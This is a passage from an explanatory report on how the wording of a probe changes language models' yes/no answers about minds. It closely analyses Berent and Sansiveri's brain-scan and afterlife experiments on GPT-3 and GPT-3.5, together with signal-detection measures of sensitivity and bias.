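# How the wording of a question changes language models' answers about minds

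## What a probe measures and what counts as a wording effect

*Davinci the Dualist* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, whether 80 psychological traits, such as telling right from wrong, would show up in a person's brain scan. The answers varied from trait to trait when the question named the trait, but the model answered "no" all 80 times when the question referred to the trait as "this".

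Researchers put questions like these to language models for different reasons. Berent and Sansiveri wanted to know how much of people's beliefs about minds a learner could pick up from text alone. Others want to know, before anyone relies on a model to deal with people, whether it can keep track of what a person knows. Either way, the conclusion they draw from the answers is unreliable if a different phrasing would have reversed it.

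The *probe* is the exact text a researcher gives the model, and the *target property* is the trait or mental state the researcher means to ask about. A *wording effect* is a change in the model's answers when the phrasing changes but the intended question stays the same.

It can be hard to tell whether rewording a question has changed its intended meaning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inference problems about what is probable, possible or certain. They wrote negative questions in two ways, with the negation inside the adjective ("Is it incorrect that...?") or as a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"). The two forms are logically equivalent, but accuracy was 52.3% with the first and 33.6% with the second, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. However, Hasan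 and colleagues point out that English speakers often say "Is it not correct that...?" when they are seeking agreement. If a model reads the question that way, it is answering a different question, and the drop is only partly a wording effect.

### How a language model gives an answer

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token it knows comes next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, write this as P(token | context). To produce a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, which Berent and Sansiveri used, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

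A researcher can also measure the probabilities of the candidate answers, such as "yes" and "no", at the point where the answer would begin, without having the model write a reply. These probabilities contain information that the written reply does not, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and a model that gives it 0.99 will both write "yes".

*Elicitation* is the choice of prompt, format and scoring that a researcher uses to get a model to show what it can do, and it affects the results. Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing the same knowledge. They either gave a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quoted those words and asked the model which word was most likely to come next. Across six models, comparing probabilities directly nearly always did best, and the two methods agreed less the further the question moved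 from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Their tests covered word prediction, grammar and plausibility, so the result applies to questions about minds only by analogy, but the same caution seems right there.

The kind of model answering also matters. A *base model* has only learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers usually train it further, first on example dialogues and then by rewarding preferred or correct answers, to produce an *instruction-tuned* (or "post-trained") model. In the brain-scan study, the model Berent and Sansiveri call GPT-3 was a base model, while their GPT-3.5, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had been through both kinds of further training.

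Post-training can change a model's answers without much changing what the model has encoded. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. On identical prompts, the post-trained version was worse at telling the texts apart in 14 of 18 comparisons, although simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could separate the texts well. Post-training corrected several models' answers on a different task, judging whether negated statements were true.

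### The yes/no score

Berent and Sansiveri turned the two probabilities into one number per question:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.12, "no" has 0.48, and the remaining 0.40 is spread over other tokens such as "it" or "maybe". The score is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20. Now suppose "yes" has 0.002 and "no" has 0.008. The score is again 0.20, but this model would almost certainly have written something else. The combined probability of the two answer words is therefore worth checking. Laubrock left a condition out of the main statistical comparisons if this combined probability was under 30%. Berent and Sansiveri (2023), in the preprint of *Davinci the Dualist*, instead told the model to answer only yes or no and checked that the first word of the reply was one of the two.

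Other researchers use log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. With two answer words, log odds carry the same information as the probability score but spread out values near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.001 and 0.0001 both round to 0.00 in a table, but their log odds are −6.9 and −9.2.

### Floor, chance and ceiling

Scores are at *floor* when they are at or near the lowest possible value on every item, and at *ceiling* when they are at or near the highest. In both cases, there is little or no difference between items to compare. If the scores are all identical, a researcher can't compute their correlation with human answers. *Chance* is the score expected from random guessing, such as 50% for a question with two options.

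Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, report results of all these kinds for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote two-sentence stories about people who are unaware of something, with several two-option questions for each story. GPT-4o scored 95.6% on one type of question, which is close to ceiling, and 49.5% on another, which is about chance. It scored 15.3% on a third type, far below chance, which means that it was systematically picking the wrong option.

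The brain-scan questions have no agreed answer key, so a score of 0.5 means only that "yes" and "no" are equally probable, although Berent and Sansiveri also call it chance. Hasan and colleagues use "floor" differently, to mean the lower of a model's accuracy on items where "yes" is right and its accuracy on items where "no" is right, so a high floor means the model is accurate on both.

### Being right, telling items apart, and answering as people do

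Studies of language models often don't distinguish these three. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They used the *false-belief task*, in which a story describes someone moving an object while a character is away (or, in the control version, while the character watches), and the model is then tested on where the character believes the object is. For each of 41 models, they compared the log odds of the old and new locations.

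In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character had seen, so those models distinguished the two kinds of story. Accuracy, a separate measure, averaged 56.4%, with a best score of 74.5%. A third measure is similarity to people, and the best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in human answers across items. The human participants were right 82.7% of the time, so a model that matched their answers perfectly would be wrong on about one story in six.

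A model can tell items apart and still get half of them wrong. Suppose positive log odds favour the old location, and a model gives −1 when the character was away and −3 when the character was watching. The shift is in the right direction, but both numbers are negative, so the model picks the new location every time and is right only for the characters who watched.

Matching human answers also doesn't show that a model reaches them as humans do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table of products can give the same results as someone who knows how to multiply.

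### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, gives a way to put numbers on this. *Sensitivity* is how well the answers separate items that should get "yes" from items that should get "no". *Response bias* is a tendency to give one answer whatever the item. Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers to items that should get "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of "yes" answers to items that should get "no". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

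d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The quantity d' is sensitivity, and c is the criterion, which measures bias. A negative c means a lean towards "yes", and a positive c means a lean towards "no".

A model that says "yes" 90% of the time to both kinds of item is 90% accurate on items where "yes" is right. But its d' is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0, because its answers carry no information about which kind of item it has read. If four fifths of the test items call for "yes", its overall accuracy is still 74%. The rates below are invented to show how the two measures change.

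| Pattern of answers | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| "No" to nearly everything | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.33 |
| Separates items, no lean | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Separates items, leans to "yes" | 93% | 69% | 0.98 | −0.99 |

The last two rows have practically the same sensitivity, although balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item) is 69% in one and 62% in the other. Real models can also have similar balanced accuracy but behave differently. Dong and colleagues tested whether models call a software tool at the right times, and found two with almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time.

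A test can completely hide response bias if every question has the same correct answer. In Gu and colleagues' stories, the main character is never aware of the key fact, so the correct answer to whether the character is aware of it is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100% on this question, and d' is undefined because "yes" is never correct.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models lean towards "no" on English questions, whether or not "no" means agreeing, whereas people tend to lean towards agreement. Hasan and colleagues found strong leans in both directions, depending on the model, so no single correction works for all of them. Their clearest case is Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On questions without negation, it was right 99.7% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 3.0% of the time when it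 was "no". It answered "yes" to nearly all of these questions, but H = 0.997 and FA = 0.970 give a d' of about 0.87, so it could still distinguish the two kinds of question to some extent.

The same reasoning applies to a model that always says "no". Suppose its true d' is 1, but its bias is so strong that it says "yes" to only one in a thousand of the items that deserve a "yes". With 40 items of each kind, a researcher would most likely see no "yes" at all. So when every written answer is "no", the model may be unable to tell the items apart under that wording, or it may be able to but have a bias strong enough to hide the difference.

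Graded scores can sometimes show whether bias alone explains a model's answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, Laubrock's models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so Laubrock estimated d' from the log odds, by checking how often an AI text got a higher "AI" preference than a human text. Some values were below zero, which means that human texts got the higher "AI" preference more often than not. Bias alone cannot produce that, because it shifts the preferences for all texts in the same direction.

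A change of wording can affect either quantity. OLMo 2, a base model in Laubrock's study, labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the two answer options in one order and 0% with the order reversed. Its d', averaged over both orders, was −0.07, so the wording had a large effect on a model that could barely tell AI-written messages from human-written ones.

A hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 makes d' infinite, so researchers cap or adjust these extremes, and the largest reported values depend on how they do it. Laubrock's method gives at most 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements. Berent and Sansiveri report 9.79 for GPT-3.5 on simple sums, where it made no mistakes, but this can't be meaningfully compared with Laubrock's maximum.

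### Three meanings of "explicit"

Papers in this field often contrast "explicit" and "implicit" versions of a test, but they do not all mean the same thing by these words. The last column gives the terms this report uses from here on.

| What differs | "Explicit" version | "Implicit" version | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the question refers to the trait (Berent and Sansiveri) | "Will distinguishing between right and wrong show up in his brain scan?" | "Will this show up in an fMRI brain scan?" | named reference; pronoun reference |
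| Which verb the last sentence uses (Trott and colleagues) | "John thinks the book is in the..." | "John looks for the book in the..." | "thinks" ending; "looks for" ending |
| What the question asks for (Gu and colleagues, who call the second kind "applied") | "Is Mary aware of the mold?" | "Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mold?" | mental-state question; behaviour question |

Berent and Sansiveri also use the word to mean asking directly whether mind and body are distinct, rather than inferring an attitude from answers about particular traits.

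Some contrasts in the table are better candidates for a wording effect than others. The named reference and the pronoun refer to the same trait, so a competent reader should answer both versions the same way. The two endings in Trott and colleagues' stories should be completed with the same word, "box" or "basket", though "thinks" can hint that the belief is false. Gu and colleagues' two questions have different answers, and the second also requires inferring what Mary will do from what she knows. A model that passes the first and fails the second may have failed because of that extra inference and not because of the wording.

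## Five wordings of one question about thoughts and brain scans

### Intuitive dualism

Many psychologists hold that people are *intuitive dualists*, meaning they tend to treat the mind as separate from the body, whatever their stated views. In *Natural-Born Dualists*, Paul Bloom describes this as having two ways of looking at the world, one for material bodies and one for immaterial souls. The hypothesis is about how people reason, so it can be true even if minds are entirely physical. *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!* distinguishes it from philosophical dualism for this reason, and adds that people are often unaware that they think this way.

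Bloom's explanation is that people understand the world in two ways that conflict. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025), which found tacit dualism even in adults who reject it, illustrates this with someone reaching for a cup of coffee. People expect objects to move only when something touches them, but they explain what a person does by what the person wants and believes. The hand is an object, and nothing visible pushes it, so the two expectations conflict. One way to resolve the conflict is to suppose that the desire that moves the hand isn't physical.

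If this is right, people who are better at working out what others believe should be more dualist. Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, found a modest correlation of this kind (r = 0.24) but notes that it doesn't establish which causes which.

In a more detailed version of the hypothesis, the one relevant here, people treat *epistemic traits* as less bodily than non-epistemic ones. Epistemic traits consist in thinking or knowing, such as telling right from wrong or having a concept of a person. Emotions and actions, such as anger or squatting down, are non-epistemic. Berent asked 240 people which traits would appear in an exact replica of someone's body, and they were less likely to say that epistemic traits would.

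Questions about life after death should produce the reverse, because the body is gone, but the evidence for that is less consistent. In Berent's experiment, the two kinds of trait did not differ significantly on the afterlife question. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* reports another experiment in the same line of research, in which participants did show the reversal.

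Other researchers doubt that intuitive dualism describes most people. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues studied six populations and found that people were more likely to expect knowledge and desires to outlast death than bodily states, but that most responses were still not dualist. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues found much the same among 10,195 people in 24 countries. After reading about a grandmother's death, 59% said that she could still love and 5% that she could still feel hunger, but the most common pattern was to answer that everything had stopped. Only 42% said that she could still know things, which doesn't fit well with the idea that knowledge seems less bodily than emotion, although this compares only two items.

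So the human pattern is a difference in degree between kinds of trait, and Berent and Sansiveri looked for the same difference in a language model.

### Why ask a language model?

People learn from the culture around them, but they may also be born with some understanding of objects and minds, so experiments on people can't easily show whether learning alone is enough to produce intuitive dualism. Berent and Sansiveri reasoned that a language model has no such inborn knowledge, so if its answers follow the human pattern, the pattern can be learned from text, at least by a learner of that type. They also predicted that a more capable model would show the pattern more strongly.

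Berent and Sansiveri were careful about what the experiment could establish. They could conclude little from a failure, because a particular model might fail for reasons specific to that model, and a success wouldn't show that people learn dualism this way. They also raise the possibility that people are dualists by nature and their writing reflects it, in which case a model trained on that writing could pick up the pattern.

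They also avoided asking directly whether the mind is distinct from the body, because Western writing discusses that question at length and a model could repeat what it had read. A model has fewer obvious places to read that telling right from wrong is less likely than anger to appear in a brain scan.

### How the experiment worked

The 80 traits came from earlier studies with people, and half were epistemic. Berent had picked the epistemic ones from a list of traits widely documented in small-scale societies, so that they would be likely to hold across cultures.

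The researchers sent each trait to the model in a separate call, so no answer could affect the next one. In the earlier human experiments, participants read about the brain scan once, at the start. The model starts fresh with every call, so every question had to mention the scan. Questions that included a trait first stated that a man called John has it ("John can distinguish between right and wrong"). Without this statement, a "no" might have meant only that people don't have the trait.

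In their preprint, Berent and Sansiveri put each question between the markers "q:" and "a:" and ended it with "You may only answer yes or no." They collected the ten most probable tokens with their probabilities and computed the yes/no score from these.

They ran this on GPT-3 (OpenAI's davinci) and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), leaving out GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for both models, two months before the article came out. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* had recommended two replacements, one of them trained similarly to text-davinci-003, but OpenAI later scheduled those for shutdown on 28 September 2026. The results below therefore come from two models on which other researchers can't repeat the experiment through OpenAI's service.

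### The five versions

The versions differ in whether they name the trait, whether they include a *category label* (a word for the kind of state, such as "thought" or "emotion"), and whether they use the word "this".

| Version | What it contains | How the final question reads |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Trait and category label | "Will this thought show up in his brain scan?" |
| V2 | Category label with "this", no trait | "Will this thought show up in his brain scan?" |
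| V3 | Category label with "a", no trait | "Will a thought show up in his brain scan?" |
| V4 | Trait named again, no label | "Will distinguishing between right and wrong show up in his brain scan?" |
| V5 | Trait referred to as "this", no label | "Will this show up in an fMRI brain scan?" |

V1 and V2 end with the same question, but V1 begins with a statement that John can distinguish between right and wrong, which V2 omits. (One sentence in the article describes V2 and V3 as containing the trait without the category, but the printed wordings and table labels show that they contain the category without the trait.) Every version except V5 also includes a sentence that begins "Suppose we scanned John in an fMRI machine". fMRI is a common way of imaging brain activity.

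Berent and Sansiveri also gave V5, word for word, to 20 people. These are the average scores, where 1 means always "yes" and 0 means always "no".

| Version | GPT-3.5, actions and emotions | GPT-3.5, epistemic | GPT-3, actions and emotions | GPT-3, epistemic | People, actions and emotions | People, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: trait and label | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.54 | | |
| V2: label with "this" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | | |
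| V3: label with "a" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.49 | | |
| V4: trait named | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 | | |
| V5: trait as "this" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

The human and model scores are on the same scale but mean slightly different things. A human score of 0.34 means about a third of the answers were "yes", but a model with the same score would nearly always write "no" at temperature 0.

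### What the category label did

When the question included both the trait and the label (V1), GPT-3.5's answers showed the same pattern as people's, but more strongly. The gap between the two kinds of trait was 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for people.

Most of this gap came from the label. V3 asks only about "a thought", an emotion or an action, without naming a trait, yet the gap grew to 0.99. V4 names the trait and drops the label. The score for actions and emotions stayed at 0.88, but the score for epistemic traits rose from 0.05 to 0.68. GPT-3.5 answered "no" when the question called telling right from wrong a "thought", and leaned towards "yes" when the question named the ability without the label. The label may not be the only cause, because V4 also replaces "having this thought" with "doing so", which makes the ability sound more like an activity.

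V4 is better evidence than V1 that the model had picked up something about the traits themselves. The remaining gap of 0.20 was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and no label could have produced it. But the result is weaker than the human one, because people said on balance that epistemic traits would not show up, while GPT-3.5 on V4 said that they would, though less often than the other traits.

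Removing the trait in V2 and V3 also leaves nothing to distinguish one epistemic question from another, so the 40 questions about "a thought" are the same text sent 40 times. The 0.01 in the table is therefore one judgement about the word "thought", and the 1.00 beside it comes from very few distinct questions about emotions and actions. For GPT-3, Berent and Sansiveri report t-tests on these versions as if there were 80 separate items. Their largest t value for the gap between the two kinds of trait, −23.40 for GPT-3 on V2, is mostly due to identical questions getting almost identical scores.

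A model's judgement about a single word could also come from something other than dualism. For example, the model might have been trained on many statements that brain scanners can't read people's thoughts. In research with people, Berent and colleagues addressed this problem by asking about body replicas and particular body parts as well as brain scans, and got similar results. They did not run those checks on the models.

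### What "this" did

V2 and V3, the closest pair in the experiment, differ only in whether the text says "this" or "a" before the label. This change took GPT-3.5's score for actions and emotions from 1.00 to 0.02. A careful reader might find V2 odd too, because it lacks the sentence about John's ability that "this thought" would refer to, but an odd question doesn't obviously call for a confident "no".

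That explanation doesn't apply to V5, which is a description of what John can do followed by a question about whether "this" will show up. GPT-3.5 scored 0.00 on V5 for both kinds of trait, compared with 0.88 and 0.68 on V4, which names the same traits. However, V5 also leaves out the sentence that puts John in the scanner. A researcher who had used only V1 would have concluded that GPT-3.5 treats thoughts, and only thoughts, as separate from the brain. A researcher who had used only V4 would have concluded that it treats both kinds of trait as showing up in the brain, epistemic ones somewhat less. Using only V5 would have led to the conclusion that it treats nothing mental, not even anger, as showing up in a brain scan.

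The zeros on V5 may not be exact. Berent and Sansiveri write that these scores had no variance, and the table has "NA" where the t value should be. But the same row gives a p value of 0.061 and an effect size of −0.42 (the difference in means divided by the spread of the scores). With 40 traits of each kind, these two figures are consistent with each other, and neither could come from identical scores. The most likely explanation is that the scores differed by amounts too small to appear at two decimal places, with epistemic traits slightly lower. Relative to the spread of scores, the difference would then be comparable to the one on V4, where the effect size was −0.53. The two figures could also be a mistake in the table. The log odds for each trait would show which explanation is right.

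### GPT-3 and the human comparison

GPT-3's answers changed much less. Apart from V5, its average scores all lay between 0.49 and 0.63, close to giving "yes" and "no" equal probability. It scored epistemic traits a little lower in every version. The label again accounted for most of this gap, which was 0.09 on V1, 0.07 and 0.06 on the versions with only a label, and 0.02 on V4, where it was no longer statistically significant.

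But "this" had a different effect on GPT-3. Swapping "this" for "a" between V2 and V3 barely changed its answers, and V5, which made GPT-3.5 answer "no" uniformly, moved GPT-3 towards "yes" (0.72 and 0.68).

The 20 people who read V5 scored actions and emotions at 0.58 and epistemic traits at 0.34, a gap about six times GPT-3's 0.04 on the same words. This rules out the simple explanation that V5 is too vague for anyone to distinguish between the traits. Berent and Sansiveri also had human scores from an experiment with the same traits but different instructions, where the gap was smaller (0.66 against 0.50). People's answers therefore also depended somewhat on wording, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

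Average gaps don't show whether a model agrees with people about particular traits, so Berent and Sansiveri also correlated scores across the 80 traits. GPT-3's answers to V5 correlated with people's answers to V5 at r = 0.296 (p = 0.008). No correlation could be computed from GPT-3.5's V5 scores, so they compared its V4 scores with people's V5 scores and found r = 0.468 (p < 0.001). I would expect this mismatch in wording to lower the correlation, if anything.

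Some of this agreement comes simply from the gap between the two kinds of trait. If people and a model both score epistemic traits lower on average, their scores will correlate even if they agree on nothing else. The published t values make it possible to estimate how much this contributes. With 80 traits, a t value for the gap converts into a correlation between score and kind of trait:

r = t / √(t² + 78)

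This gives 0.55 for people on V5, 0.26 for GPT-3.5 on V4 and 0.31 for GPT-3 on V5 (ignoring the signs, which are the same for all three). If a model's answers resembled people's only in this gap, the correlation between them would be the product of the model's figure and people's, or about 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for GPT-3. GPT-3.5's actual correlation is far higher, and about 0.40 remains after removing the effect of trait type. For GPT-3, only about 0.16 remains, which could easily be chance with 80 traits. So on V4, GPT-3.5's answers seem to have partly matched people's on which particular traits show up in the brain. A researcher who had used only V5 would have seen no sign of this.

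### The afterlife questions

GPT-3.5 might give epistemic traits low scores because of a general tendency in how it answers, unrelated to bodies. To check, Berent and Sansiveri asked it whether the same 80 traits would persist after John's death. On this question, an intuitive dualist should no longer score epistemic traits lower, and might score them higher.

The five versions followed the same plan as before. V1 was "Will he still be able to have this thought after he dies?", V4 named the trait again, and V5 was "Will this still be the case after he dies?" GPT-3.5 answered "no" to every trait in every version, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.00.

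People in the earlier experiments were told to assume there is an afterlife, so the researchers added a sixth version to give GPT-3.5 the same instruction. It began with the assumption that people "do continue to exist in some capacity" after they die, then used the wording of V1. GPT-3.5 still answered "no" every time.

Assuming an afterlife clearly affected people's answers. The 20 people told to assume one scored epistemic traits 0.13 higher than the other traits. The 20 who were not told this gave scores near the bottom of the scale, and the difference was only 0.032, though still statistically significant.

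Berent and Sansiveri connect the model's uniform "no" to earlier work on the same model. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran text-davinci-003 on 14 psychology studies, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1, a setting at which they expected the answers to vary. In six of the studies, the answers to a key question varied so little that the planned analysis was impossible. They named this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to questions of politics or moral judgement as if each had one correct answer. The parallel with the afterlife study is loose, since Park and colleagues repeated each question many times, while Berent and Sansiveri asked about 80 different traits once each.

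Park and colleagues also found that rewording could overturn some of these fixed answers. On a question about its political views, the model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, and as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the order of the options. Most of the other fixed answers they tested stayed the same when the order changed. Uniform answers can therefore depend entirely on the wording, as GPT-3.5's did in the brain-scan study, or stay the same under every wording researchers try, as they did in the afterlife study. A straightforward interpretation of the afterlife answers is that the texts the model learned from mostly treat death as the end of a person's abilities. The uniform "no" on the brain-scan question has no similar interpretation, because GPT-3.5 leaned towards "yes" for the same traits when V4 named them.

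Berent and Sansiveri count the afterlife result as partly supporting dualism, because GPT-3.5 scored epistemic traits lower for the brain scan but not for the afterlife. This seems too generous. Every afterlife score was already 0, so the same tendency to mark down epistemic traits couldn't have shown up there. Overall, though, they call the evidence for dualism mixed, and suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned two conflicting tendencies, one towards separating thoughts from the brain and one towards treating death as final. They also say the results don't imply that the model holds beliefs about minds or bodies.

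### The researchers' explanation of the pronoun result

Berent and Sansiveri offer a linguistic explanation for the brain-scan zeros. In V5, "this" is an *anaphor*, a word that gets its meaning from something earlier in the text, and it stands for distinguishing between right and wrong. They propose that GPT-3.5 struggled to make that connection. They say this fits known limits in how GPT models handle syntax, although the work their preprint cites tested DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. They also mention a broader possibility, that human thought relies on something like algebra, with symbols that can stand for other things, and that models of this kind may not be able to learn it fully from text. If they are right about the pronoun, the 80 "no" answers to V5 are not evidence of how GPT-3.5 treated thoughts or emotions, because the model had not identified which trait the question was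 about.

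## Whether the pronoun caused the failure

Berent and Sansiveri's explanation of the zeros on V5 amounts to the following argument:

1. V4 and V5 ask the same question, except that V4 names the trait and V5 calls it "this".
2. GPT-3.5 also went wrong with "this" in V2, so it had a general difficulty with the word.
3. A model that cannot tell what "this" refers to will answer "no" every time.
4. Therefore, GPT-3.5 answered "no" to all 80 traits on V5 because it could not tell what "this" referred to.

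All three premises are doubtful, though the conclusion may still be true. Parts of the study suggest that GPT-3.5 could connect "this" to an earlier sentence.

### What else differs between V4 and V5

The table compares the two versions for the trait of telling right from wrong. The word counts leave out the instruction to answer yes or no.

| | V4 | V5 |
|---|---|---|
| How the question refers to the trait | By name | As "this" |
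| Is John in a scanner? | Yes, a sentence supposes it | Not stated |
| Is he using the trait at the time? | Yes ("while he is doing so") | Not stated |
| Whose scan is it? | "his brain scan" | "an fMRI brain scan" |
| Length | 32 words | 16 words |

The missing scan sentence is probably the most important of these differences after the pronoun. In V4, John uses the ability while he is in the scanner. A reader of V5 has to guess whether John is thinking about right and wrong during the scan, and even whether the scan is his.

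V4 also refers back to the trait, using "doing so" for distinguishing between right and wrong. But the question then names the trait again, so a model could answer it without working out what "doing so" means.

For the 80 traits, Berent and Sansiveri did not run a version that described the scan and then asked about "this" alone, or one that named the trait without describing the scan. The drop in scores from V4 to V5 therefore combines the effects of everything in the table. Changing one thing at a time would separate the causes. The redesigned experiment later in this report does this, but it can't be run on the original GPT-3.5 because OpenAI has withdrawn that model.

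### "This" in the other versions

The word "this" doesn't always make GPT-3.5 answer "no". V1 uses it twice ("this thought" or "this emotion"), and GPT-3.5 still separated the two kinds of trait very clearly.

V2 is identical to V1 except that it omits the opening sentence about what John can do. Without that sentence, the average score for actions and emotions fell from 0.88 to 0.02. GPT-3.5's answers were mostly "yes" when "this emotion" had something to refer to and "no" when it didn't, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that can identify what "this" refers to.

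"No" may be a sensible reply to V2. If someone asks whether "this parcel" will arrive today and nobody has mentioned a parcel, the natural response is "Which parcel?" The instruction to answer only yes or no ruled out that kind of reply, and "no" at least avoids confirming something about an emotion that nobody has described. The model's high confidence is still odd, but it doesn't show that the model misread the word.

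Some evidence suggests that even the older GPT-3 could tell whether a text had introduced something to refer back to. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (2022) compared sentences that introduce a thing with similar sentences that don't, and measured the probability that models assigned to a continuation mentioning the thing again. GPT-3 generally favoured that continuation more when the thing had been introduced, as people do. But it matched people only loosely, and the study's five models agreed with one another on fewer than a third of the items.

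In Berent and Sansiveri's results, GPT-3's average scores were nearly the same with "this" as with "a", which doesn't support their claim that GPT-3 struggled with "this" as well.

V1 doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 identified which emotion "this emotion" referred to. On V3, the word "emotion" was enough to get a "yes" even though the text contained no particular emotion, so the model could have relied on that word in V1 too. V5 has "this" without the word "emotion", and a model could interpret "this emotion" correctly but still fail on "this" alone.

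### What "this" could mean in V5

Another problem with the argument is that "this" in V5 could refer to at least three things, which call for different answers. The argument relies on "this" having one obvious meaning that GPT-3.5 missed.

| What "this" refers to | What the question then asks | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ability | Does a capacity that John has, but may not be using, appear in a scan? | Usually "no", because fMRI records activity during the scan |
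| The fact that John has the ability | Could someone learn from a scan that John can tell right from wrong? | "No", or "only indirectly" |
| An episode of using it | Does anything appear while John is telling right from wrong? | "Yes" |

English usage gives some support to reading "this" as a fact. Webber (1989) studied pronouns that refer to the meaning of one or more clauses rather than to a person or object. *Processing of It and This in Written Narrative Discourse* (2019) describes Webber's later analysis of 177 examples from books and newspapers, in which "it" tended to refer to something named by a noun phrase and "this" to a proposition or event in the previous clause. *Handling Verb Phrase Anaphora with Dependent Types and Events* (2018) distinguishes a "this" that stands for a whole proposition from a phrase that refers to an earlier event.

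V5 describes an ability ("John can distinguish between right and wrong") but no event, so a reader who takes "this" to mean an episode has to make one up, whereas V4 describes one. On the other two readings, "no" is a defensible answer for every trait on the list, including anger, because being able to feel anger is different from being angry in the scanner.

So GPT-3.5 could have resolved "this" correctly and still answered "no" 80 times. It would only have needed to use the same reading each time, and all 80 questions had the same form.

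The 20 people who read V5 were instead split on both kinds of trait. Some may have read "this" as an episode and others as an ability, or they may have disagreed about what brain scans can show.

The ambiguity might also have widened the gap between the two kinds of trait in people's answers. Someone squatting (or trying to) during a scan is much easier to picture than an episode of having a concept of a person. If people chose the episode reading more often for actions and emotions, they would have said "yes" to those more often, even if they weren't intuitive dualists. The study can't show how much of the human gap on V5 arose this way.

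### Why the answer was "no" and not "yes"

Failing to resolve "this" doesn't by itself favour either answer. A model that couldn't resolve it would fall back on some default, which could as easily be "yes" as "no". GPT-3, for example, leaned further towards "yes" on V5 than on any other version.

A natural explanation is that the two models had different response biases on a short, underspecified question. GPT-3.5's further training could have produced this difference, but that is only a guess, because the models may also differ in other ways.

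The shift in default would have to be large. If every action and emotion had the average score, the log odds of "yes" would be about 2.0 on V4 and below −5.3 on V5. But rewording could change this model's answers a lot even when no pronoun was involved, as Park and colleagues found when they reworded a question about its politics.

It's also unclear whether a failure to resolve "this" would produce such uniform answers. The first sentence of V5 still names the trait, and a language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text. Words like "anger" or "right and wrong" would probably affect the answer a little, even if the model never connected "this" to them. A score of 0.00 for every trait would also require a strong lean towards "no", which may be enough to explain the zeros without a failure to resolve "this".

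The stray effect size in the published table suggests that the zeros hide slightly lower scores for epistemic traits. If so, the trait still influenced the answer, which would be evidence that the model didn't completely fail to connect the question with the sentence before it. It wouldn't show that the model chose the right referent.

### What happened when the answers were known

Before the main experiment, Berent and Sansiveri tested both models on questions with known answers (described in the supplement to their preprint). One set of questions covered nine abilities that brain scans can detect. Three were sensory (recognizing faces, shapes and colors), three were movements (of the lips, hands and legs), and three were cognitive (recognizing colors, melodies and English sentences). Color recognition appears in both the sensory and cognitive groups.

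Each question came in two forms. In one, John was scanned while using the ability, so the correct answer was "yes". In the other, he was scanned after his death, so the correct answer was "no". The researchers wrote both forms in the style of V1, with a category label, and in the style of V5, with "this" alone in the final question.

Unlike V5 in the main experiment, the V5-style questions in this pretest described the scan first. They are therefore close to the version missing from the main experiment, which keeps the scan sentence and changes only the reference to the trait.

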